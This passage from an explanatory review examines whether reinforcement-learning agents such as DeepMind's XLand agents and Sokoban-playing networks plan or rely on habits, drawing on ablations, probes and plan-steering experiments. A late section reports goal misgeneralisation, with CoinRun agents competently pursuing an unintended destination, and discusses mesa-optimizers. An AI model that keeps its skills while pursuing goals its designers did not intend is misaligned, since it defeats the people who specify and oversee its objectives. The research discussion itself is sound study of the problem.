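Bauer and colleagues also compared two copies of the Adaptive Agent playing together with one copy paired with a player that acts at random. On 216 test tasks that one player can solve alone, the two copies did much better. This shows that a capable partner helps, but the copies could help each other without either one representing what the other is trying to do. If both know the goal and the useful objects, each can carry on from wherever the other left things. The partners also had identical training, which makes coordination easier. The results don't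 show that the Adaptive Agent could have discovered how to lead the follower that defeated the XLand agent.

### The wrong path, several times over

The agent's most surprising failure involves the two Object Permanence tasks, which have no tools or hidden rules. The agent has to choose a path at a fork after losing sight of both cubes, with the yellow cube on the right and the black cube on the left. The tasks differ only in whether the goal is the yellow cube or the black one.

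With few trials, the agent scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube. Video on the project's website shows the agent exploring only the left-hand path for several trials and earning nothing. An agent with a memory for failure should do better, even if it has forgotten where the yellow cube was. It would choose the correct path half the time on the first trial, and if it failed, it would always choose correctly on the second.

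Bauer and colleagues suggest that training gave the agent a preference either for black cubes or for things on its left. If the agent prefers black cubes, its goal does not fully determine which object it pursues. If it prefers going left, it may have the right goal but a bad habit in choosing how to reach it. Swapping the cubes would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that prefers black would then go right.

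The bias also undermines the agent's better result in the mirror-image task, because if it goes left by default, it will find the black cube whether or not it remembers where the cube was. The two tasks are therefore much more informative together than alone.

### Showing the agent what to do

The bias disappeared after one demonstration. An expert controlled the avatar during the first trial while the agent received its usual observations and stored them in memory, and the agent took control for the remaining trials. It had never seen a demonstration in training, but after watching the expert walk to the yellow cube once, it reliably went there itself.

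It can't have done this just by replaying the expert's movements, because the avatar faces a random direction at the start of each trial. The agent also scored higher than the human demonstrator on this task. It must have learned something about where the reward was or which path to take, and used its own skills to get there.

If there are only two paths and the cube is at the end of one of them, finding nothing on the left means the cube is on the right. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore learn as much from an empty left path as from finding the cube on the right. The Adaptive Agent learned quickly from a rewarded trial on the right but slowly from unrewarded trials on the left. This is more consistent with a tendency to repeat what has worked than with careful elimination.

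Across the probe tasks, demonstrations from the further-trained copy of the agent raised the median score for every number of trials. The agent still did worse than the demonstrator on its first attempt afterwards. How much it benefited depended on what it had to copy:

- If the solution used one or two production rules, the agent usually triggered the right ones immediately. An exception was the task in which it first has to destroy a black sphere, a step that it did not seem to remember.
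- If the solution used three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. In Irreversible Production, however, it behaved optimally despite needing three rules, apparently because the objects for the last one were close together.
- In Small Workstation, it knocked into objects that the demonstrator had avoided, and then faced situations that the demonstration did not cover.
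- Demonstrations helped on short routes but not on long, winding ones.

Memory limits may explain some of this. The agent stores a record of its last 300 steps, or 40 seconds of play. It can draw on older events only through traces they left in the stored activity. When a demonstration is long, its beginning starts to drop out of the record as soon as the agent takes over.

Human demonstrations didn't help with Spacer Tool or Transform to Transport, which suggests that the agent didn't fail only because it never happened to try the right method. The demonstrations showed the two objects coming together and the reward arriving, which should have been enough for an agent that could learn the effect of an unfamiliar action by watching. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the tasks may be too different from anything in training.

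Even after a demonstration, the agent could have failed at Spacer Tool because it lacked the control to carry out the solution. In Transform to Transport, it may have forgotten part of the sequence, as it did in other tasks with several steps. The demonstrations therefore don't prove that the agent can't plan, but they show that its success depends heavily on whether the solution resembles its training, even when it has just seen that solution.

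### One trial left, or eight

The Adaptive Agent's first-trial scores are almost identical whether it has one trial or eight. An ideal agent would often play the first trial the same way in both cases. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, the best first move is a random guess however many trials remain, because guessing gives both a chance of reward and information for later.

The number of trials matters when the agent has to give up reward to get information. Suppose there are ten spheres instead of three. The agent can see which one is right from the top of a tower, but climbing it takes a whole trial. With one trial, the agent should guess. With eight trials, guessing and eliminating gives it 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.8 = 3.6 successes on average, while climbing the tower first guarantees 7. An agent that planned how to explore would climb the tower only if it had enough trials left.

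Bauer and colleagues offered two explanations, that exploring differently may not earn more reward on these tasks and that training discouraged it. The three spheres fit the first, and the tower shows how strong the second could be. The Adaptive Agent's discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward that arrives one ten-second trial later counts for 47% as much, and a reward one 40-second trial later counts for only 5%. If each success is worth 1 when it happens, the discounted totals over eight trials are as follows.

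| Length of each trial | Guess from the start | Climb the tower first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 40 seconds | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Training would still favour the tower in short trials, but in the longest ones it would favour guessing, even though guessing leads to about half as many successes. The agent's apparent short-sightedness could therefore reflect what training rewarded rather than a failure to learn.

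The test also has a weakness, because the agent's inputs give the exact number of remaining trials only up to five, and a separate signal indicates that there are more. Training episodes had at most six trials, so that signal may never have been on during training. The agent could have learned to use counts up to five and still have ignored the unfamiliar signal. Comparing one trial with six would avoid this problem. Identical scores also don't guarantee identical behaviour, because two ways of exploring can earn the same reward. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the agent plans its experiments around the time it has left.

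### More than the last trial

The agent could have made much of its improvement simply by repeating what it did in the last trial if it went well and changing something if it didn't. In the three-sphere task, this routine does nearly as well as remembering every failure. But with ten spheres, an agent that avoids only its most recent failure has a 69% chance of success on the tenth trial, while one that remembers all its failures is certain to succeed.

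To find out whether longer memory helps, Bauer and colleagues trained versions of the agent on episodes of up to 24 trials instead of 6 and extended the effective memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200. They kept the number of stored moments the same but spread them over a longer period. Storing more moments would have made the comparison ambiguous, because earlier experiments had shown that a larger memory helps even when the whole episode already fits inside the smaller one. A small recurrent network summarised what happened between the stored moments, and adding this network alone made little difference.

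Training on more trials had the largest effect, and it helped even without the longer memory. That part of the improvement could come from a better exploratory routine. Extending the memory helped further, but only in agents trained on the longer episodes. These agents kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play, whereas the original stopped after about 13 trials.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the agent combines information from many trials rather than reacting only to the last one. The agent did better with a longer memory, which supports this conclusion because the extra memory could help only if the agent used older events. This result counts against the simplest kind of exploratory heuristic, but an agent that kept a long list of failed combinations would benefit in the same way without predicting anything.

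This result is harder to reconcile with the agent that kept taking the left-hand path. The memory experiment measured performance over many generated tasks, where remembering which objects to combine and where to find them had helped throughout training. At the fork, the agent had to use a failure to change its choice of direction, against an existing bias. An agent can make good use of old failures in the generated tasks and still repeat a recent one at the fork.

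## How much of the adaptation comes from the breadth of training?

If persistence is a broadly useful habit, it should get stronger as the training tasks become more varied and weaken on tasks unlike any of them. To test this, researchers would have to change only the variety of the tasks. Few experiments do this, because those that widen the range of tasks usually also change how tasks are selected, use a larger network or use a better teacher.

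### Removing parts of XLand's training

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In the first set, they trained new agents from scratch and measured participation (the share of tasks with any reward). With the full method, participation reached 84% after 16 billion steps. They then removed dynamic task generation (the filters that match tasks to the current agent), the zero discount that self reward-play applies whenever the reward changes, and self reward-play itself. Each removal lowered participation considerably, and an agent with none of the three learned no meaningful policy. Its task space was still the same size, so breadth alone can't be enough to produce persistence.

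The second set of ablations covered later training, in which agents copied a teacher for the first 4 billion of 20 billion steps. It compared agents by their 10th-percentile score, which reflects how an agent does on its weakest tasks. Without population-based training, which replaces weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, the best agent's score fell by about 20%. A simpler network architecture lowered it by roughly another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation lowered it the most, by about 65%.

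That last figure comes from a narrower range of tasks, because the filters remove trivial and hopeless ones. The agent did better on the more useful tasks that remained, so the figure isn't evidence for breadth.

The architecture result suggests that some of the XLand agent's readiness to change its approach may come from the design of its network rather than from its training tasks. DeepMind's network first summarises the agent's observations without using the goal. It then uses the goal to pick out the relevant parts of the summary, and does the same for each option in the goal. If it predicts more reward from one option than from the goal as a whole, it switches to that option.

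### More tasks, and more kinds of room

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tests breadth more directly. Bauer and colleagues compared agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with agents trained on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). A game here is a goal and its production rules. They kept the teacher, the task filter and the number of training steps the same. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger of the two networks gained more. Bauer and colleagues suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, or learning things that hold only for its tasks.

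The agents could overfit despite the 200 million tasks available, most of which they never met. The program ran each accepted task for 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps allowed at most about 11 million tasks. If those tasks were set in only 4,000 worlds, the agent would meet each world nearly 2,800 times, compared with about 220 times for 50,000 worlds. The smaller set of worlds gave the agent far more opportunity to learn particular layouts and particular combinations of rules.

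This is good evidence that variety in training improves adaptation. It is weaker evidence about how agents handle blocked routes, for the same reasons that the Adaptive Agent's other scores on generated tasks are.

A second comparison changed the kind of variety. Some agents trained in 4,000 different worlds, while others trained in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. Both groups had 50,000 games. In the varied worlds, performance kept improving with network size up to the largest network tested, whose Transformer had 75 million weights. In the empty room, performance began to fall beyond 42 million weights.

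The two groups also had different teachers. The teacher for the varied worlds had trained once from scratch, while the empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations that began with agents from the original XLand. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the tasks. They also tested each group only in its own kind of world. The experiment therefore suggests that a large network needs complex tasks to be worth its size, but not that an agent trained in an empty room would give up more easily in a complicated one.

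Task selection and teaching also mattered. Agents trained on randomly picked tasks did much worse than agents trained with either of DeepMind's selection methods. Selection by regret worked best, particularly when the agent had many trials. Without a teacher, a network with 265 million Transformer weights did worse than one with 23 million, although both trained on the same broad tasks. When both copied a small teacher for the first 4 billion steps of training, the larger network did better.

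### One game against many

Agents can learn to use tools without a broad set of tasks. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, described by Baker and colleagues in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), played only one game. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. This blocked the seekers' usual route, and they eventually found another by riding on top of boxes.

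However, the seekers found it through weight changes over a very large number of games. In the DeepMind experiments, the weights were fixed when the ramp went missing. Broad training seems to help an agent adapt immediately, without further training. The XLand agent could play a version of hide-and-seek on its first attempt, although its tactics were simpler. As a hider, it often ran up a ramp and stayed on the opposite side of a platform from its opponent. As a seeker, it followed its opponent closely.

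The hidden rules of the Alchemy benchmark, which inspired the production rules of XLand 2.0, change from one episode to the next, so an agent has to discover them by experiment. According to Bauer and colleagues, an earlier meta-learning agent with a small Transformer did only marginally better there than a random heuristic. So frequently changing rules were not enough to make an agent experiment well. The Adaptive Agent also had a bigger network, better task selection and more varied worlds, and we can't tell which of these made the difference. It would help if DeepMind's tests also included a scripted player that combined objects at random and avoided known dead ends, because its score would show how well such a simple habit works in XLand 2.0.

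### A car that has to back up

DeepMind never released XLand, so other researchers have built their own open task spaces. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent receives the position and velocity of every object but has no memory. After training agents for 5 billion steps on random puzzles, Matthews and colleagues tested them on 74 held-out, hand-designed levels. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without further training, but made slow progress on the large ones.

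Variety without selection failed again, as an agent trained on unselected puzzles did worse on the large levels than one that acted at random. The more successful agents trained on puzzles with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on that puzzle. This product is 0 for puzzles the agent always or never solves and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for those it solves half the time.

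In Car-Ramp, one of the held-out levels, a car has to jump a gap to reach its target. Driving straight at the gap doesn't build enough speed, so the car must first back away. This reduces its reward, because the agent earns a little for getting closer to the target and loses a little for moving away. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The broadly trained agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a little further training.

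This is some of the best evidence that broad training can help with a blocked route. Without a memory, the agent can't have ruled out failed attempts one by one, so something in the scene must have led it to reverse. But a 5% success rate doesn't suggest that it had worked out the solution. Its actions are partly random, so a weak tendency to back up near a ramp would be enough to produce that rate. Further training could strengthen that tendency.

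Matthews and colleagues stress that Car-Ramp is an exception, since they saw this kind of result on only 2 of the 74 levels. On another level, Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the broadly trained agent learned more slowly than one that started from scratch. Broad training may have left it with habits that didn't suit the level.

In another test, the target was at the top of the level, where the agent could not reach it. The agent steered a car and a thruster-driven body to a position underneath the target, and did slightly less well with a snake. The small reward for closeness can explain what looks like determination, because it makes this the best thing to do and had encouraged the same behaviour throughout training.

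### Goals of an unfamiliar type

In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) moved the goals and production rules of XLand 2.0, including dead ends, to a flat grid. In their experiments, the agent saw neither the rules nor its goal, so it had to discover both from what happened and what earned reward.

Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training and then tested the agent on 4,096 tasks with those goals, giving it 25 trials on each. It scored far lower than on familiar types of goal, even on the simplest benchmark, where the agent doesn't have to create any objects. In a separate experiment with familiar goals, the agent was still well short of the best possible performance after a trillion steps of training on the most varied benchmark, ten times as many as the Adaptive Agent had.

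An agent that had learned to test the types of goal it knew from training would fail in just this way. But the experiment is a harsh test of the goal interpretation, because an agent can't pursue a goal that it has no description of. The network may also have contributed to the failure. Its memory was a plain recurrent network, and the Adaptive Agent also failed to adapt when it used one.

### Which kind of variety?

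*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes breadth that comes from adding tasks under fixed rules, which helps an agent generalise within one environment, from breadth that comes from widening the range of environments. For robots, the most useful variety seems to depend on what will be new. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which some policies trained with one object in up to 16 scenes and others with up to eight objects in a single scene. All were then tested on eight new scenes and eight new objects. Each kind of variety helped most with new examples of the same kind, though varying the objects was more effective overall. If the same holds in XLand, training in many rooms that all have ramps may do little for an agent in a room without one.

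In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of variety. Their grid world, Banyan, asks the agent to make an object by combining or transforming others in the right order. The agent sees the whole grid and a description of the object it must make, but not the recipe. A combination that uses up a needed object ends the episode with a penalty. Seth and colleagues varied the number of layouts, the objects in each recipe, or the structure of the recipes, and then switched the agent to a new set of tasks. They measured the transfer gap,

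Δ = (success at the start of the new set) − (success at the end of the old set).

An agent that drops from 80% to 30%, for example, has a gap of −0.5. Increasing any of the three kinds of variety brought the gap closer to zero. An agent could also have a gap of zero by doing equally badly on both sets. Still, a single fixed routine can't easily explain the result for recipe structures, because each structure requires its own order of steps, whereas one order can work in any layout.

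Seth and colleagues then let the weights keep changing over a sequence of ten sets of tasks. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures in each set, the agents' final success rate rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth, although these agents kept getting better at the first set, from 77% to 93%, without practising it again. Larger networks and a Transformer memory didn't fix the lack of progress on new sets, and Kinetix produced the same pattern.

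Seth and colleagues report that the agents kept improving at what all the tasks had in common but stopped learning what was specific to the new ones. We might expect this from a broad habit that improves with practice but becomes harder to adjust to particular cases. However, the result is about learning in the weights, while the Adaptive Agent adapts within its memory.

### Agents that start from a language model

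DeepMind's more recent agent is much more capable, but it is weaker evidence of what open-ended training does by itself. *SIMA 2* describes tests in two games held out of training, the Viking village-building game ASKA and Minecraft, which had 50 tasks with 15 starting configurations each. The researchers also tried the agent in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model, but judged those results only qualitatively. In the games it had trained on, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. The held-out games have unfamiliar menus and mechanics, but they require many familiar skills, such as gathering resources and crafting. They test whether those skills carry over, but they don't remove a known method and leave another available.

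SIMA 2's persistence could also have come from people. Its base model, Gemini, was trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about Minecraft, and most of SIMA 2's game data consisted of recordings of human players. A smaller set of examples, to which Gemini added reasoning, included correcting errors and standing still after completing a task, both of which the XLand agent had to learn from reward. Even when SIMA 2 teaches itself in a new world, Gemini suggests the tasks and provides the rewards.

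The same complication arises with language-model agents that operate software. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes training models with reinforcement learning on 3,255 generated tasks, which they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The models' improvement on held-out tasks varied widely.

| Starting model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 18.2% |
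| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, already finetuned on 15,000 examples | 42.6% | 59.0% |

The first two models began only about 7 percentage points apart, but one gained 14 points and the other 43. A model's earlier training probably had a large effect on how much it could gain from the new tasks. The researchers had also discarded about half of the candidate tasks because OpenAI's o3 model failed all 16 attempts at each. As in XLand, this gave the agents little experience of tasks where giving up would have been sensible.

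Variety seems to matter for these agents. In *DIVE* (2026), increasing training examples of one kind from 12,000 to 48,000 mainly improved familiar routines, while more varied examples helped more with unfamiliar tasks. When the training was more varied, reinforcement learning also added more to what the models had learned by imitation. But neither result shows whether the training created a way of handling obstacles or drew out one that the model had already learned from text.

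### Does breadth favour habits?

The benefits of variety fit the heuristic interpretation, but they don't count against the other one. A network that sees thousands of layouts can't rely on remembering any of them. It could use routines that work in most rooms, or it could learn how objects behave and work out what to do. Either approach would improve with variety and get worse in worlds where objects behave differently than they did in training.

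Training on varied goals encourages a network to represent them. In Kinetix, the goal never changes, so the agent can always move the green shape towards the blue one. In XLand, the same scene can call for different actions depending on the goal, which favours at least a stopping condition that depends on the goal. The theorem that sufficiently general agents must have learned to predict their environments gives some reason to expect more than a stopping condition. But whether an agent uses predictions to choose its actions depends on the consequences of mistakes as well as the variety of goals.

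Suppose a recipe has six steps and the agent chooses from three combinations at each one. If the first wrong choice ends the episode, as it can in Banyan, an agent that guesses will succeed about once in 729 episodes, so it has to know what its actions will do. If wrong choices carry no penalty and the agent remembers them, it needs only two guesses per step on average, or 12 in all. Trial and error then works well enough that training creates much less pressure to replace it, however many different recipes there are.

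The Adaptive Agent's training fell between these two arrangements, since a dead end could ruin a trial but the agent often had another trial. The XLand agent's goals were varied, but its training was closer to the second arrangement because the agent could nearly always undo a mistake.

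## What has been found inside smaller agents that replan?

Reading a network's internal states can show what information those states hold. To find out whether the agent uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Researchers have done this with smaller networks that play grid games.

### An agent that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can trap it in a corner and make the level unsolvable. Looking ahead therefore matters more than it did for the XLand agent, which could undo almost any mistake it made in training.

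Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates this memory three times, in steps called ticks. After training for 250 million moves, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on. It is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

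Earlier work had shown that DRC agents solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that the agents plan, but a complicated heuristic might also benefit from the extra computation. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence of planning inside the network. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

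### Finding the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

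They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activity. For each possible value k, a probe calculates the score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers for one square and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. It picks the value with the highest score. With only 160 weights in all, such a probe can't solve Sokoban by itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the board instead of the network's memory.

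The table gives macro F1 scores, averaged from the results Bush and colleagues report for each value. An F1 score combines how often a probe is right when it predicts a value with how many of that value's true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The macro score gives all five values equal weight, so a probe can't do well by predicting "never" for every square. The ranges cover the network's three layers.

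| What the probe reads | Agent's next direction onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, a 3 by 3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The network, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| The network, a 3 by 3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The network's memory therefore contains far more information about the agent's future moves than a simple probe can get from the board. Reading the surrounding positions in memory adds little, so most of the information about a square is stored at its matching position.

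Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained larger probes on the whole memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The plan is more like a map marked with directions than a list of moves.

### How the plan grows and changes

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes appeared gradually over the first few ticks, and several could grow at once. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because each side covers only part of the distance.

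The network also revises routes that won't work. In one level, the shortest route for a box leads down through a corridor, but pushing the box in would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target beyond it. The network first plans the short route, then replaces it with a longer one within a few ticks. In other levels, it first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. The agent can make these corrections without first pushing a box the wrong way, whereas the XLand agent had to move its cubes to find out which arrangements failed.

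More time improves the plan. Holding the agent still for five steps gives it 15 extra ticks, and over those ticks the arrows become better predictions of what it will do. Bush and colleagues also built levels with one box and target at the end of a corridor and another box and target side by side at its entrance. Pushing the box at the entrance onto its target, which is the obvious move, blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two extra steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. A search that spreads back from the far end would need more time in a longer corridor, but there is no obvious reason why a fixed reflex would.

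The closest parallel to a missing ramp is a set of levels in which a new wall appears after the agent's first step and blocks its planned route. In all five published examples, the network formed a new route around the wall. In the reverse test, Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to that route in three of the five published examples and stayed with the longer one in the other two. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. An agent that kept comparing every available route would have switched each time.

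These examples show that an agent can have a working plan and still miss an easy improvement. Because they were selected, we can't infer from them how often the network replans successfully.

The network forms plans even when there is no player on the board to carry them out. It still connects boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later disappears. This looks more like a routine that starts whenever boxes and targets are present than a deliberate decision to plan. Even so, unlike moving objects at random, the routine searches for a way to reach a particular result.

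### Writing a plan into the network

Probes can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues changed the plan by adding a probe's weights for one value to the memory of a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added "never" to the squares along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

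| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the short route. The rest of the effect is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan.

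Writing part of a plan into the network can also help the agent. In another 200 levels like those with the corridor, the agent solved none without extra time, because it always blocked the corridor. Bush and colleagues added one arrow that marked the agent as stepping into the entrance. The arrow didn't refer to the box, but the agent often moved the box out of the way and solved the level, particularly when the researchers made the change in the second layer. The network seems to have adjusted the rest of its plan to fit the added arrow. This is hard to explain if each arrow only triggers a particular movement.

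### The mechanism behind the replanning

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already used probes to find plans in a similar DRC agent trained for 2 billion steps. The agent often paused for a few steps before acting, and its plan changed faster during those pauses. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the same network plans.

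Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, and 59 of the 96 channels carry the plan. In many of these, high activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

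The plan develops in four main ways:

- Weights that respond to boxes and targets activate the first few squares of each route.
- Other weights spread this activity from square to square. They continue a straight line more strongly than they turn a corner, so the network tends to try going straight first.
- Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and weakens it. An alternative at an earlier junction can then take over.
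- Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

The third of these lets the network abandon a blocked route. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. The change prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, and 48.9% in channels for nearer moves.

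The weights that spread a route also encode which square each move leads to, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning, without being trained to predict the board. The same structures appeared in four more networks that started from different random weights.

However, the network tends to choose whichever route connects a box to a target first, even though the agent loses 0.1 of a point at each step and so should prefer short routes. The first route to connect is usually the shorter one, because routes grow at a limited speed. To separate the two preferences, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one, but switched to the shorter one when they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one.

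Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The description fits, but the goal is narrow. It is the same in every Sokoban level, so the weights that respond to targets can encode it. Unlike the XLand agent, this agent never has to process a new goal and search for something different.

A small change in the shape of an obstacle can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

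### Other networks and another game

The DRC's memory suits Sokoban unusually well because it has a place for every square. Bush and colleagues therefore also studied a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. It kept similar information about each square, and its plans developed from block to block instead of from tick to tick. Writing plans into it also changed its behaviour, although the researchers had to make the changes four times as strong. So planning in Sokoban doesn't require recurrent memory, but the ResNet still processed the board as a grid.

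The evidence is much weaker in Mini PacMan, a game where the player eats food in a 13 by 13 maze while ghosts chase it. The same probe for the agent's direction found little in a DRC agent trained on it. After trying other concepts, Bush and colleagues found that probes could partly predict which squares the agent would enter within the next 16 steps. The predicted squares often formed paths towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. But the scores were fairly low, and it was unclear whether the network stored the directions of these moves or only the squares. The researchers call these results "very preliminary", and they didn't try writing plans into this network. Trying several concepts until one works also makes it more likely that the one they found only correlates with the real cause of the agent's behaviour.

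Moving ghosts can make a long plan useless within seconds, so the agent may have had little reason to plan as far ahead as in Sokoban. If so, the kind of planning an agent learns depends heavily on the game.

The Sokoban study has also become a test for AI agents that do research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents the game and a trained Sokoban agent, and asked the team whether the trained agent forms plans. Without internet access, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the original paper, over three runs. It did best at using probes to find information about the plans, and less well at explaining or changing them. It did not discover that the trained agent searches for plans from both ends.

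This gives some support to the probe results, because other investigators reached them again by experiment. It's much weaker evidence than an independent replication, because Chung also worked on the original study, the scoring rewarded agreement with that study, and the language models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. But remembering the paper probably wasn't enough to recover the findings, since another team of AI agents with the same materials recovered only 6.1% of them. The exercise isn't evidence about whether agents plan in other games.

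### Changing the destination instead of the route

Bush and colleagues altered the route, but the boxes still had to reach the targets. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing the goal itself. Their network moves a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network therefore seems to have learned more than one goal, and to choose between them based partly on the layout of the maze.

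Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often steer the mouse towards a different place without retraining the network or moving the cheese. Their control was only partial, which makes sense if other parts of the network also carry information about the cheese or favour the corner.

Part of this network's goal is a signal that marks a location, and the rest of the network can steer towards whatever location is marked. This fits the definition of a represented goal quite well, because the signal specifies where success lies and helps cause the agent's movements. But it doesn't show that the network compares possible routes before it moves, since it could follow the signal using habits for getting through mazes. By contrast, we know a good deal about how the Sokoban network finds its routes, but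 the experiments didn't redirect it to a new goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses CoinRun, the game in which agents ran past the coin to the end of the level, as an example of goal misgeneralisation. This is when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. The CoinRun agents still ran and jumped past obstacles competently, whereas in an ordinary failure an agent becomes clumsy or confused.

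The agent might represent the end of the level as its destination, or it might represent no destination and just keep moving right, jumping over whatever is in the way. Its behavior would look the same in most levels either way. We therefore can't infer from an agent's skill at getting past obstacles what it is trying to reach, or whether it represents a destination.

The XLand agent's varied goals make this kind of mistake less likely, because an agent that always headed for one corner would fail most of its training tasks. Smaller biases can still persist, and the Adaptive Agent's repeated choice of the left-hand path may be one.

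### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Each of these experiments examined a particular network. *General agents contain world models* proves more generally that, under certain conditions, any sufficiently general agent must have learned to predict its environment.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it doesn't change over time. The agent sees the whole state, always takes the same action in the same circumstances, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Researchers can then work out an estimate P̂ of each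 probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore carry more accurate information.

The proof works by offering the agent choices that reveal what it has learned. Suppose a slab thrown at a ledge stays there with probability 0.7, and the agent can always retrieve it and throw again. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy either by turning left and then making ten throws of which at most r succeed, or by turning right and then making ten throws of which more than r succeed. The agent can't influence how many throws succeed, so it should turn in the direction that requires the more likely result.

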